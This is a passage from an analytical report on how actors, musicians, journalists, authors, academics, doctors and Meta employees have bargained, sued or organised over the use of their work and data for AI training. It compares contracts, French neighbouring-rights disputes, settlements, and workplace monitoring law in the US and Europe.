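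TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the two sides left "significant additional value" undefined. An arbitrator will have to decide, for instance, whether saving money counts. The words "to the motion picture" suggest that it shouldn't, since making a film for less doesn't make it better, but a producer could argue that the savings paid for something else on screen.

Before the talks, observers expected the union to ask for a simpler rule, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" in the industry. It would have required producers who used a synthetic performer to pay into a union fund what a human would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was unacceptable because the use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. They had given a similar reason for refusing to price training licences.

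For a role worth $50,000, the tax would have cost a producer $50,000. Under the 2026 contract, a producer who persuades the arbitrator may pay nothing, while one who fails may owe more than $50,000, because damages can exceed what a human would have earned. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argues that this uncertainty deters producers, and that a process of about a month would disrupt shooting schedules. He is probably right while synthetic performers remain a novelty. If arbitrators begin to accept them, producers will learn which arguments work and the uncertainty will shrink, whereas the cost of the tax would have stayed the same.

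None of these rules governs the material used to create a synthetic performer. The union can contest a synthetic performer's appearance in a film, but the actors whose performances were used to train the model had no right to refuse that use.

### What the vote shows about consent

SAG-AFTRA's members ratified the contract with 91.4% in favour on a turnout of 19.3%, according to Screen Daily, so about 18% of eligible members voted yes. The contract binds everyone in the bargaining unit, including those who voted against it or didn't vote. In 2023, 78% voted in favour on a turnout of 38%. Members may have been content this time, or they may have been less engaged without a strike.

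Actors also had to vote on the whole package, which combined the AI terms with annual raises of 3%, a pension merger and casting rules. An actor who disliked the training clause but needed the pension could not vote on them separately. The vote gives the union good authority to sign the contract, but it is weak evidence that actors agree to any particular use of their work.

### Adverts, games and directing

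The 2025 commercials contracts, as SAG-AFTRA summarised them, do require actors' consent before anyone uses their data to train AI. An advertiser also needs consent to create a replica and again to generate a performance with it. It then owes the actor one and a half times the usual session fee, plus fees for holding and running the advert. Other terms remove the economic advantage of using a synthetic performer, much as the "Tilly Tax" would have done in film.

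Advertisers could probably concede this more easily than studios could, because an old car advert has little value as training data compared with a film library. Advertisers are also used to paying performers again each time they extend a campaign, so another payment tied to use would have seemed familiar.

Video game performers took longer to settle. They went on strike in July 2024, mainly over AI, and by April 2025 the union had signed more than 195 games to interim agreements that included AI terms. Performers could work on those games while refusing work from the large companies, which pressured those companies by helping their competitors. The union suspended the strike in June 2025, and members ratified a new contract the following month. It requires disclosure and consent for digital replicas, and lets performers suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike.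 Film actors won a similar strike protection a year later.

The directors negotiated with less open conflict. Their 2023 contract required that a person do a director's work, but it did not cover AI training. DGA (2026) announced that the new contract renews that rule, gives directors control over AI-generated footage, and creates an employer-funded training programme for members. These terms protect a director's authority on her own production but don't give her a right to keep her earlier films out of a training set.

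SAG-AFTRA also bargains separately with Netflix. *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract* (Fuster, 2026) reported a provisional agreement on 17 November 2026.

### Scanning in Britain and dubbing in Germany

Equity, the British performers' union, has tried to use refusal as a bargaining tool. In December 2025 it asked members who worked in film and television whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to get Pact, the producers' association, to agree to AI protections. About 75% responded, and 99% of them said yes. That turnout was far higher than SAG-AFTRA's, but Equity had asked a smaller group a single question about something that happens to them at work. The ballot was only indicative, and under British law a union must hold a formal ballot before its members can take industrial action with legal protection. An actor who refused a scan on the strength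 of this vote could therefore have lost the job.

German dubbing actors began turning down work from Netflix in January 2026. Their association, the VDS, objected to a new contract clause that it read as letting Netflix train AI on their recordings without saying what it would pay. The VDS commissioned a legal opinion on the clause, and Netflix warned that it might have to release titles with German subtitles instead of dubbing.

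The German dispute shows a limit of the American contracts, which let one group of workers consent to the automation of another group's jobs. In 2023 SAG-AFTRA let producers use a replica to dub an actor into another language without her consent. The 2026 contract requires her consent for films and series that start shooting from July 2027. If an American actor agrees, a replica of her voice can speak German, and the person who used to dub her in Berlin loses the work. The dubbing actor has no say, because the American bargaining unit does not include her.

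### Musicians: a payment clause from 1999

Musicians who play on major-label recordings work under the Sound Recording Labor Agreement. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), which has about 70,000 members in the United States and Canada, negotiates it with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records. The union held rallies over AI during the talks in March 2026. On 20 October it launched a public campaign called "Human Made, Human Paid".

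Houghton (2026), in *AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign*, lists three demands. Musicians want a right to approve or refuse the use of their recorded performances for AI training or for synthetic clones, credit whenever recordings with union players enter a training dataset, and a direct share of what the labels earn from AI developers, including licence fees and royalties. Credit could matter a good deal for enforcement, because a musician who doesn't know that her recording is in a dataset can't ask to be paid for it.

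Talks were due to resume on 3 November 2026. When the campaign began, the union had won none of the three demands.

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) is also arguing in court that the existing contract entitles musicians to payment. Universal and Warner sued the AI music companies Suno and Udio in 2024 for copying recordings. Both labels settled with Udio in 2025, and Warner also reached a deal with Suno. The AFM sued in June 2026, alleging that the labels had licensed recordings to AI companies without notifying or paying the musicians who played on them.

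The case depends on a "new use" clause from 1999, which Complete Music Update's *AFM insists ‘new use’ clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026) explains. If a label uses a recording in a way the contract does not cover, it must pay the musicians as though it had called them back to record for that purpose, at the rate in the union agreement for that kind of session. For example, a label that put an old recording in a film would have to pay the musicians film rates.

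No union agreement sets a rate for AI training. The labels argue that the clause therefore has no rate to apply and that they owe nothing. The AFM answers that the clause covers all new uses, including those without an established rate. It argues that the labels agreed to pay for new uses in return for the freedom to reuse recordings in ways nobody could foresee in 1999. As a fallback, it says that people will stream AI-generated music or add it to videos, and that union agreements already set rates for both.

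The union has the stronger argument about the clause's purpose, since a clause for unforeseen uses would help little if it covered only uses that already had a price. The labels' reading fits the clause's mechanism better, because a court can't easily calculate a session fee for a kind of session that doesn't exist. In August the labels asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that AI pay is a matter for collective bargaining. Judge Edgardo Ramos was still considering the request in September, according to *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026). If he lets the case proceed, the labels may have to disclose their licences and a list of the recordings they handed over, and musicians would learn more from these than from any contract in this section.

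Local 802 AFM (2026), the New York branch of the American Federation of Musicians, thinks musicians have leverage because AI companies need millions of recordings and a model can't use music that is missing from its training data. This is the reasoning behind a data strike, but musicians can't withdraw existing recordings because the labels own them. They can only refuse to make new ones, and a developer with a licence to decades of old music may not be affected for some time.

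Many musicians are not covered by the contract. *Independent Musicians Submit "We Need a Union" Petition* (Moderelli, 2025) describes a campaign that called on the AFM either to represent independent artists, partly because of AI, or to step aside.

### Why likeness has won stronger terms than text

The terms differ most in who can refuse training. In the table, "replicas" means digital replicas.

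| | Screenwriters, 2026 | Film and TV actors, 2026 | Actors in adverts, 2025 | Session musicians, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Written notice of some training licences | The same, plus 48 hours before a scan | Follows from the need for consent | Union claims a right to notice; labels dispute it |
| **Consent** | None for training; right to object reserved | None for training; required for most uses of replicas | Required for training and replicas | None for training; union demands it |
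| **Payment** | Open to discussion | Open to discussion for training; usually due for replicas | 1.5 session fees, plus use fees, for a replica's performance | In dispute |
| **Limits on replacement** | AI cannot count as a writer | "Significant additional value" test | Terms that remove the cost advantage of synthetic performers | Union demands a veto over clones |
| **Audit** | Meetings on AI use at least twice a year, on request | Notice of licences, but no inspection of training data | Plans for a service to monitor where adverts run | Possible disclosure through the lawsuit |
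| **Remedy** | No set penalty in the training clause | Arbitration, with open-ended damages over synthetic performers | Arbitration | Lawsuit pending |

Ownership explains much of the pattern. A studio can own a script outright, but an actor keeps her right of publicity even when the studio owns the footage. *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), published by the artists' advocacy site The Trichordist, similarly argues that a label's copyright in a recording does not include the performer's identity. SAG-AFTRA puts more weight on bargaining, describing replica consent as an exception to the employer's copyright that the union won, like the existing rules on reusing clips. Both explanations are probably right. The studio owns the scan, but using it in a new film without permission would be legally risky in many states, so studios already had some reason to agree to what the union asked for.

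SAG-AFTRA can also use labour law to argue that employers must bargain over replicas as a matter of wages and hours, because a replica replaces work that a particular actor would otherwise have been paid to do. No arbitrator had ruled on this argument when the union published its answers, but it is easier to make than the claim that employers must bargain over the sale of a film library.

Actors also have more bargaining power over the use of their likeness than writers have over training, because nobody else can supply a particular actor's face, while a developer can easily find a substitute for one writer's scripts. An actor can also see a replica of herself on screen and complain, whereas a writer usually can't tell whether a model was trained on her scripts.

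Recorded music allows a fairly clean comparison, since a singer and a guitarist may work on the same track for the same label. Under the terms in *Contract Bulletin A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025) from SAG-AFTRA, the singer's union, she is entitled to 48 hours' notice of a session to replicate her voice, and to pay for that session. If the label releases a purely synthetic vocal instead, it must pay streaming royalties into a fund as though a human had sung it. The guitarist's union is still demanding a veto over clones. Few listeners could identify a session guitarist by ear, so he has a much weaker claim that an AI system has imitated him in particular.

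The commercials contracts show that performers can also win the right to consent to training, at least from employers who lose little by agreeing. But most of the stronger terms protect a performer only when someone can recognise her in the result, so they do little to control what a model learns from millions of performances at once. They also have little effect on a chatbot's values, because a chatbot learns mainly from text, where the unions have obtained the least.

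## What journalists, authors, academics and doctors have negotiated

Developers pay a good deal for licensed text, but most of the money seems to stop at publishers and platforms. The usual evidence is the count by Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, in which only 7 of 24 major data deals paid the people who created the material. They gathered deals from 2020 to 2025 out of company filings, announcements and press reports, and recorded whether the creators received anything. Then they described the other 17 as rewarding only intermediaries. Their own table is less clear than that:

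| Payment to creators | Deals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, under a licence or commission | 7 | HarperCollins, Le Monde, makers of unpublished videos |
| Yes, under a legal settlement | 1 | Authors of books that Anthropic copied |
| No | 9 | News Corp, Reddit, Wiley |
| Unclear, partial, variable or not applicable | 7 | Taylor & Francis, Shutterstock, Chegg |

Excluding the settlement and the unclear cases, 7 of the remaining 16 deals paid creators. Some entries aren't licences. One is the sale of a 49% stake in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and another is Salesforce's takeover of a software firm.

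The count also gives small and large deals equal weight. News Corp's licence to OpenAI is worth more than $250 million over five years, while the video makers shared about $5 million. Among the deals that paid creators, only Mercor's is on News Corp's scale. Mercor takes in about $450 million a year, but the experts it hires are data workers, paid by the hour to write new training material. So creators of existing work do worse by value than by number of deals. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also map buyers and sellers across a larger set of 78 deals, but they report no count of creator payments for that set.

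A count of payments also doesn't show whether the creators could have refused. Le Monde and HarperCollins both count as "yes", but only HarperCollins asked the people whose work it was selling.

### Le Monde and the French right to a share

Le Monde's journalists get their share because of a law that France passed with search engines and social networks in mind. The EU's 2019 copyright directive gave press publishers a "neighbouring right", which is separate from the author's copyright and lets them charge online platforms for reusing their articles. The Sénat's *Renforcer l'effectivité des droits voisins des éditeurs et des agences de presse* (2026) explains that France adopted the rule that same year. Platforms must negotiate payment for anything beyond links, isolated words and very short extracts.

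Journalists have a right to an "appropriate and equitable share" of that payment, according to French Business Law's translation, *Article L218-5 of the French Intellectual Property Code*. Each company negotiates the percentage with its unions. If talks fail, either side can go to a national commission chaired by a state representative. Half of the other members represent publishers, and half represent journalists and authors. The commission looks for a compromise and, if it finds none, sets the share itself. Journalists can therefore get a share without owning their articles or threatening a strike. American screenwriters have won only a meeting where payment may be discussed.

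In March 2024, Le Monde became the first French news organisation to sign with OpenAI. The year before, it had told AI companies that they could not train on its site without an agreement. Le Monde announced that the deal covered training and ChatGPT's answers, but excluded photographs and material from news agencies. Its later agreements with Perplexity and Meta are about answering users' questions. Le Monde shares 25% of the revenue from all three deals with its staff journalists as a yearly bonus, according to *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive* (Brooker, 2026).

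Le Monde has not published how much the deals bring in. If the 25% were divided equally among its newsroom staff of about 570, each person would get roughly €440 a year for every €1 million of annual revenue from the deals.

The value of the 25% depends on whether it applies to all the licensing revenue or only to the part labelled as neighbouring rights. In 2024 Le Monde said the OpenAI money included "a share of neighboring rights" and promised the newsroom a portion of those rights. Brooker describes the 25% as a share of all the licensing revenue. If the two companies labelled €4 million of a €10 million deal as neighbouring rights, a quarter of the whole would be €2.5 million, but a quarter of the labelled part would be €1 million. The publisher and the AI company can choose the label because they write the contract, and it isn't obvious that a right designed for the online reuse of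 articles extends to training a model on them.

At Publihebdos, a French publisher of local weeklies, the journalists' union SNJ asked for 30% of all licence income or, failing that, 40% of the part that counted as neighbouring rights, but got neither. The Commission droits d'auteur droits voisins' *Décision n° 2026/02* (2026) records that two other unions signed for 22.5% of neighbouring rights. They were too small to bind the company alone, so they put the deal to a staff vote, which approved it. The commission then closed the SNJ's case because there was a valid agreement.

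The SNJ had also objected that the agreement set a €30 payment threshold for the period from October 2019 to the end of 2024, which would leave some journalists with nothing. This implies that their share for more than five years of work was below €30.

### What it takes to collect

A dispute at Elo Presse, which publishes trade magazines about pig farming, dairy and supermarkets, shows how slowly the right can work. The SNJ applied to the commission in January 2025 for a 50% share. The company offered 25% and wanted to exclude money Google had paid to settle past claims. While the case was pending, according to the union's delegate, management "forgot" a negotiating meeting. The Commission droits d'auteur droits voisins' *Décision n° 2026/04* (2026) set the share at 25% and included the Google money, nearly fifteen months after the union applied.

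Elo Presse didn't know the terms of most of its licences either. It had handed its rights to a collecting society, DVP, which negotiates one contract with each platform for all its members and keeps the terms confidential. Elo Presse received only a slip showing the amount, so its journalists were trying to negotiate a percentage of a figure that their employer could not predict.

Such secrecy is common. An explanatory note to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale said that publishers and journalists had reached few agreements, partly because journalists had difficulty finding out what the platforms paid. Journalists at Agence France-Presse receive a flat sum. SNJ-CGT (2026) demands a percentage instead, along with access to the contracts and payment for staff on local contracts abroad.

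A bill that the National Assembly adopted in March 2026 would make publishers tell journalists' organisations how much they receive. Taillé-Polian, Bonnet and colleagues had also proposed a minimum share of 25% for journalists in *Amendement no AC7*, which passed. The Senate's June summary of the bill mentions the disclosure duty but no minimum share.

Most of the money so far comes from search engines and social networks. DVP collected €21.4 million from such deals in 2025. A quarter of that would be a little over €5 million for the journalists of 409 publishers and agencies. AI licences may add to this, but the French system will give journalists a share of the money without any say over the licence, so a reporter at Le Monde who doesn't want OpenAI to train on her articles would be paid but couldn't refuse.

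### American newsrooms

News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, reached an agreement with OpenAI in May 2024. GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* reports that The Atlantic and Vox Media followed a week later, and that journalists objected to such deals. In the US they had little legal basis for objecting, since their employers own the articles and no statute gives staff a share of the proceeds.

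The NewsGuild, the main union for American newspaper journalists, has been fairly successful in bargaining over AI in general. Its *In France, AI profits go to reporters* (around September 2025) counts 43 contracts with protections such as limits on replacing staff, labels on AI-generated content and committees on AI ethics. None of the protections it describes gives journalists a veto over licensing or a share of the income. The union's president, Jon Schleuss, says the union has brought up revenue in several negotiations, and that companies refuse to give even basic details of their deals.

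Under American labour law, an employer must give a union the information it needs to bargain over a mandatory subject. Because it is unclear whether archive sales are a mandatory subject, the court reporter's union may be unable to insist on negotiating over the licence, or to see it.

The union also supported a bill in Congress that would have let publishers bargain jointly with technology platforms, but only once the bill directed 70% of the licensing revenue to journalists. The bill would have left American journalists better off than French journalists, at least on paper, but it did not become law.

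### HarperCollins asks its authors

News Corp also owns HarperCollins, so people who own their work can be compared with people who don't under the same parent company. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its nonfiction authors a chance to license their books for AI training. Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024) set out the terms. The licence lasts three years and pays $5,000 a book, split evenly between author and publisher. Authors have to opt in, and their $2,500 share does not count against their royalties.

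HarperCollins had to ask its authors for permission. The Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal* explains that an ordinary trade publishing contract grants the publisher specific rights, in book form and in excerpts, and leaves all other rights, including AI training, with the author. The Guild praised HarperCollins, Cambridge University Press and McFarland for recognising this, and contrasted them with some academic presses.

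An opt-in lets an author refuse but gives her hardly any power over the price. The developer can do without any one book, as it can do without the lone blogger's posts, so she can only accept or decline the standard $2,500. Fortune (2024) quotes the writer Daniel Kibblesmith, who declined and said he would "probably do it for a billion dollars".

HarperCollins won conditions that a single author could hardly have obtained. The AI company, which many in publishing believe to be Microsoft, agreed to limit how much text its model repeats word for word and not to train on pirated books. The arrangement was quite good in that HarperCollins negotiated for many authors at once and each could still say no. Its weakness is that HarperCollins kept half the money and answered to its shareholders rather than to the authors.

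Agents also confirmed that the offer was a one-off addendum and did not add an AI right to the authors' contracts. They had reason to check because publishers had rewritten freelancers' contracts after losing the *Tasini* case. A new author with little bargaining power may find an AI clause in her first contract, and nobody would then need to ask for her consent again.

### Wiley and the academic presses

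The Bookseller's *Wiley set to earn $44m from AI rights deals* reports that Wiley, an American academic publisher, had earned $23 million from AI deals, expected another $21 million, and was not letting authors opt out. Wiley said that authors would be paid under their "contractual terms".

This conflicts with the "no" that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas recorded for Wiley. Fortune describes the $23 million deal as covering academic and professional books, whose authors normally earn royalties, so at least some of them probably received money. Researchers seldom earn royalties on journal articles, however, and a contract that provides no payment for sales will usually provide none for AI licences. "Contractual terms" can therefore mean payment for some Wiley authors and none for others.

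Taylor & Francis caused more anger in July 2024, when academics learned of its $10 million deal with Microsoft. The Bookseller's *Wiley, Cambridge University Press and Oxford University Press confirm AI partnerships* reports that it too pointed to the royalties in authors' contracts and said it had limited word-for-word reproduction. HarperCollins obtained much the same protection but, unlike Taylor & Francis, asked its authors for consent.

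Academics are in a weak position to negotiate over AI training, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Many sign over their copyright to get an article published, because their careers depend on publication far more than on royalties. They could refuse to write or review for a press that licenses their work, but a young researcher who did so would damage their own career long before the refusal hurt the press.

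Wiley's AI licensing business has since grown. Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025) describes a further $20 million licence that included books and articles from other publishers. Wiley's research division recorded $16 million of AI licensing revenue in one quarter, about as much as its entire sales growth over the year. When Wiley sells other companies' content, an author may be two contracts away from the developer, and her publisher may have little say in how the developer uses her work.

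### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

The largest sum authors have received came from a lawsuit. Judge Alsup's June 2025 ruling left Anthropic free to train on books but liable for the pirated copies it had kept. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so a trial over those copies could have ruined the company. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works, according to Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit*.

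Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files from pirate libraries. Many were duplicates, and the settlement class included only books that had an ISBN and had been registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Registration is an American formality that many foreign authors and small publishers skip, so Anthropic owed them nothing under the settlement, even if it had copied their books from the same libraries.

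For most trade books, the default was to split the settlement money equally between author and publisher. That leaves an author with about $1,500 before lawyers' fees, which is less than HarperCollins's authors could get by agreeing to a licence. The licence is a slightly worse deal than these figures suggest, because it permits future use, while the settlement releases Anthropic only from claims over what it had already done. The company also had to destroy the pirated files.

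An author who disliked the terms could leave the class and sue Anthropic separately. If she did nothing, she stayed in and gave up her claim. She could not refuse the training, and destroying the files did not undo it. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025, after sending the lawyers back to improve the claims process for authors.

Authors Guild chief executive Mary Rasenberger called the agreement "an excellent result", and it probably is as compensation and as a deterrent to piracy. But the settlement gives developers much more reason to buy books than to seek authors' consent. A developer can meet the standard Alsup set by buying and scanning one copy of each book, without asking any author, for perhaps $20 a book rather than $3,000.

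### What education unions bargain over

American professors often have a better claim to their work than journalists do, because universities have by custom let them own what they write. Who owns recorded lectures and course materials is less certain, and a university could license them or use them to build a teaching system.

The American Federation of Teachers gives its local unions model contract language on AI. The topics in AFT (2026) include intellectual property and a right to audit generative AI systems, along with staff development, workload, job security and a shared role in making policy. A local union could use the intellectual property clause to bargain over training AI on lectures.

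Nearly all the recent contract wins that the federation publicises concern the use of AI tools at work. Eastern Illinois University may not lay off union staff because of generative AI. The City University of New York must put a member of its instructional staff in charge of every course. Brown University must notify its postdoctoral researchers' union about AI policies that affect working conditions, and the agreements at Miami and Oregon State provide for committees to discuss the subject. None of the passages quoted from seven contracts restricts training a model on what the staff have written or recorded.

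None of these contracts bans training on staff's work, but two clauses come close. The University of Michigan needs written consent from its librarians, archivists and curators before it reproduces their voice or likeness with AI, which is essentially the digital replica rule that actors won. At Heartland, a community college in Illinois, a committee can ask to see AI suppliers' contracts and data collection rules, which would at least let staff find out if a supplier was training on their work. Since the federation chose these contracts as successes, it would presumably have featured a ban on training if it had known of one.

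The Berkeley Labor Center in California has a much larger collection. For *Negotiating Tech*, Kresge (2025) reviewed over 500 American union contracts and included provisions on workplace technology from more than 175 of them. The inventory includes clauses that predate generative AI, and its published summary gives no separate figure for clauses on training data. Kresge compiled it as a resource for unions and did not draw a random sample, so even an exact count would not show how common such clauses are across the country.

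Unions bargain over AI tools before training because staff notice a new marking system the day it arrives, and employers usually have to negotiate over changes to workload and job security. Training happens at another company, where staff can't see it, and the harm may take years to appear. A union with limited bargaining power will therefore tend to focus on the marking system.

### Doctors and the Foresight model

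In Britain, doctors objected to the training of an AI model on data that was mostly about patients rather than doctors. The model, Foresight, predicts a patient's next medical event, such as a diagnosis or a hospital admission, much as a language model predicts the next token. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a national version on records of about 57 million people in England, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The records stayed inside a secure system run by NHS England, the body in charge of the health service.

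When the researchers announced this in May 2025, leaders of general practitioners (GPs) said nobody had consulted them. GP surgeries had supplied part of the data during the pandemic for research on Covid-19. The joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (the doctors' union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (the GPs' professional body) questioned whether permission for Covid research extended to training a general model of people's health. The committee asked NHS England to stop the processing, refer itself to the data protection regulator and explain who had approved the project.

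NHS England defended its safeguards but paused the project within weeks. Few of the groups in this section have stopped a use of data so quickly, and the doctors had not threatened a strike. Unlike the reporter, a GP practice is the "data controller" for its patients' records, which makes it legally responsible for how others use them. The health service also needs the practices' cooperation if it wants more GP data in future.

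The doctors argued that patients confide in them on the understanding that the information will stay within limits, and will say less if they stop believing that. They did not ask for payment or a share in the model. Their argument is strong, but it does not show what the patients wanted. Nobody had asked the patients about Foresight, and they had not chosen the BMA or the Royal College to speak for them. Some might have been glad to contribute to a model that could predict heart attacks. The doctors could insist that NHS England follow the terms on which it had collected the data, but they could not consent to new terms for 57 million people.

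Foresight also shows that a representative training set can still raise objections about consent. Its records covered nearly the whole population of England, so they were about as representative as training data can be. The objection was that the people responsible for the records had agreed to a different use, and adding more patients would not have resolved that.

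## Disputes over recorded work and automation

Disputes over scripts, recordings and articles begin after the work is finished. But in April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began recording its American employees while they worked, to train AI models on how they did their jobs.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Paul and Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters that Meta's Model Capability Initiative would use software on employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots for context. The software ran only on listed apps and websites, but RTÉ reported that the list covered hundreds of websites, including Google, GitHub and Slack. Gmail was also listed. When staff worried about their private messages, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, suggested not checking personal email on a work computer.

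According to an internal memo, the reason for the programme was that Meta's models still struggled with simple tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A model learns little about these tasks from web text. The recordings pair a snapshot of the screen with a log of what the person did next, so a developer can train a model to predict the action from the screen.

Meta promised not to use the data to assess anyone's performance. But according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Bosworth also described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. When an employee asked how to opt out, he said nobody could on a work laptop. Platformer adds that the programme excluded staff in Europe because privacy and employment law there would not allow it.

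In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled. Meta had barely begun to collect the recordings, so they can't have replaced those workers. Many employees still concluded that they were training their own replacements, and Bosworth's memo gave them some reason to think so.

Meta's staff had no legal right to withhold data from their work and no union to bargain over it, although by the economic reasoning about substitutes they should have been in a strong position. The data was scarce, and Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's superintelligence team, had said in 2024 that no pool of valuable data for training agents was "just sitting around anywhere". The obvious substitute was data from contractors, which Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, considered worse. He told a staff meeting in May that models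 learn from watching "really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire.

### A petition, a pause button and a leak

On 12 May, flyers appeared in at least five of Meta's American offices, urging staff to sign a petition against the programme. TNW's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reports that the flyers called the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". The petition warned of security breaches and regulatory trouble, and staff feared the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. One engineer wrote in a widely shared note that taking data from their screen without consent was exploitation.

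The flyers and the petition both cited the National Labor Relations Act. The Act protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their working conditions, even without a union, so Meta could not lawfully fire them simply for signing. But without a majority union, Meta had no duty to bargain or to answer the petition. More than 1,800 people eventually signed, about 2.3% of the 78,865 staff Meta had before the layoffs. Many of the rest worked outside the United States, and others may have been afraid to sign a month after hearing that Meta would lay off a tenth of its staff.

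Meta made its first concession in June, when it let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. TNW's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* reports that about 1,500 people had signed by then. According to People Matters, only a few groups could get a complete exemption on request, such as remote workers with slow connections and staff who handled sensitive material. Pausing protects employees during private tasks such as booking a medical appointment, but doesn't help those who object to training the model at all. The organisers continued to demand that Meta scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever".

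On 22 June Meta paused its employee-tracking programme after an employee filed a formal security complaint. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that, according to an internal notice, employee data in 45,000 database tables had been open to anyone in the company. The tables held private conversations, transcriptions and performance data, and one employee told colleagues that the exposed files included tax and medical records, according to Quartz (2026). Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

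The programme was still on hold in September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said it had suspended the programme rather than cancelled it, and that participation would be optional if it resumed. "Optional" could mean that employees would have to opt in or that they could opt out. The company has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings it already had.

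It is unclear how much the petition achieved. Meta very likely added the pause button because of it, since the company's memo on the changes acknowledged that staff wanted more control. The leak led to the suspension, though the petition's signatories had predicted one, and the protest may have made it harder for Meta to fix the permissions quietly and carry on. Meta had resisted objections about consent but stopped quickly once someone could point to a broken rule about handling data, as also happened with the Foresight model in England.

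### Organising in Britain

Some of Meta's British staff responded by trying to form a union, although the software recorded only employees in the United States. They joined with United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the Communication Workers Union, and recruited through a website, Leanin.uk, named after the book by Meta's former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) quotes a London employee who said that colleagues had long considered high pay a fair trade for the risk of layoffs, but that invasive monitoring and "absolute disrespect" had changed their minds.

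The same employee believed they needed 500 sign-ups for recognition. Meta has about 5,000 staff in Britain, so 500 is the 10% that a union has traditionally needed to apply for compulsory recognition. If the employer resists, the union must show majority support. Even compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays by default, so Meta could still decline to bargain over recording.

A rival union has since got further with Meta. In September, the company agreed to let Prospect, which represents over 160,000 workers, speak to its British staff about membership (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union strikes deal with Meta to open up access*). Unions were due to gain a legal right of access the following month, so Meta gave up little by agreeing early. The agreement does not commit Meta to bargain with Prospect.

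Small groups of workers sometimes get monitoring software removed. At Build Rocket Boy, a Scottish game studio, managers secretly installed it on work devices and removed it after 40 people filed a grievance. They still have not told staff what it collected or why, according to the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, and a union has begun legal action. Workers who lost their jobs at Oracle, the American software company, were less successful. More than 600 of them signed a joint letter asking for better severance, and said Oracle had used them to train AI systems before dismissing them. Bansal reports that the company would accept only individual letters. The workers sent those too, but got nothing.

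### What works councils can block

In much of Europe, employees can have a say over such software without first winning union recognition. In Germany and Austria, they can elect a works council, which represents everyone at a workplace and is legally separate from the unions.

A German employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technical equipment "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Meta's promise not to use its recordings in performance reviews would therefore not have removed the need for agreement. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides, so a council can delay and reshape a system but cannot always stop it.

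Austrian works councils have a stronger veto over the most intrusive systems. Where monitoring affects human dignity, the employer needs a works agreement, and no board can impose one if the council refuses. *Künstliche Intelligenz darf unterstützen, aber nicht ausspionieren* (2026), a statement from the Austrian trade union federation ÖGB, gives as examples GPS tracking and recording work performance through the tools people use. A keystroke logger fits the second example well. In a workplace without a council, the employer needs only each employee's consent, which is a weaker safeguard.

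These powers cover monitoring, so they affect training only indirectly. A council that blocks a keystroke logger also stops the company from collecting keystrokes to train on. But a company already holds years of its employees' emails, code and customer calls. It can copy these into a training set without installing any monitoring software, which would make a German council's monitoring right harder to invoke. Austrian law comes closer to covering this case because the council must also approve many systems that process staff data beyond basic personal details. However, a board can override the council's refusal in these cases.

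In 2024, a labour court in Hamburg ruled against a works council that had tried to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts, partly because the employer could not see what they typed. The council's right to intervene depended on whether the employer could monitor its staff, so what the chatbot's developer might learn from their prompts did not trigger it.

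The main protection for data an employer already has is the GDPR's requirement to keep to a stated purpose. Compliance lawyer Jean Gan made this argument about Meta in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026). Gan wrote that companies used to look at activity logs for security or IT support, and that turning them into training data usually requires a new legal basis, "not just a fresh email to staff".

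A works council's agreement can set enforceable limits on secondary uses of staff data, but breaking them may cost an employer little. One German employer had agreed with its works council to copy a few details about staff into new personnel software for testing. It copied more than that, including salaries and home addresses. In 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded €200 to the employee who sued. An employer who expects to pay that amount only to the few people who sue may not worry much about the limits.

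### Does consultation cost the employer anything?

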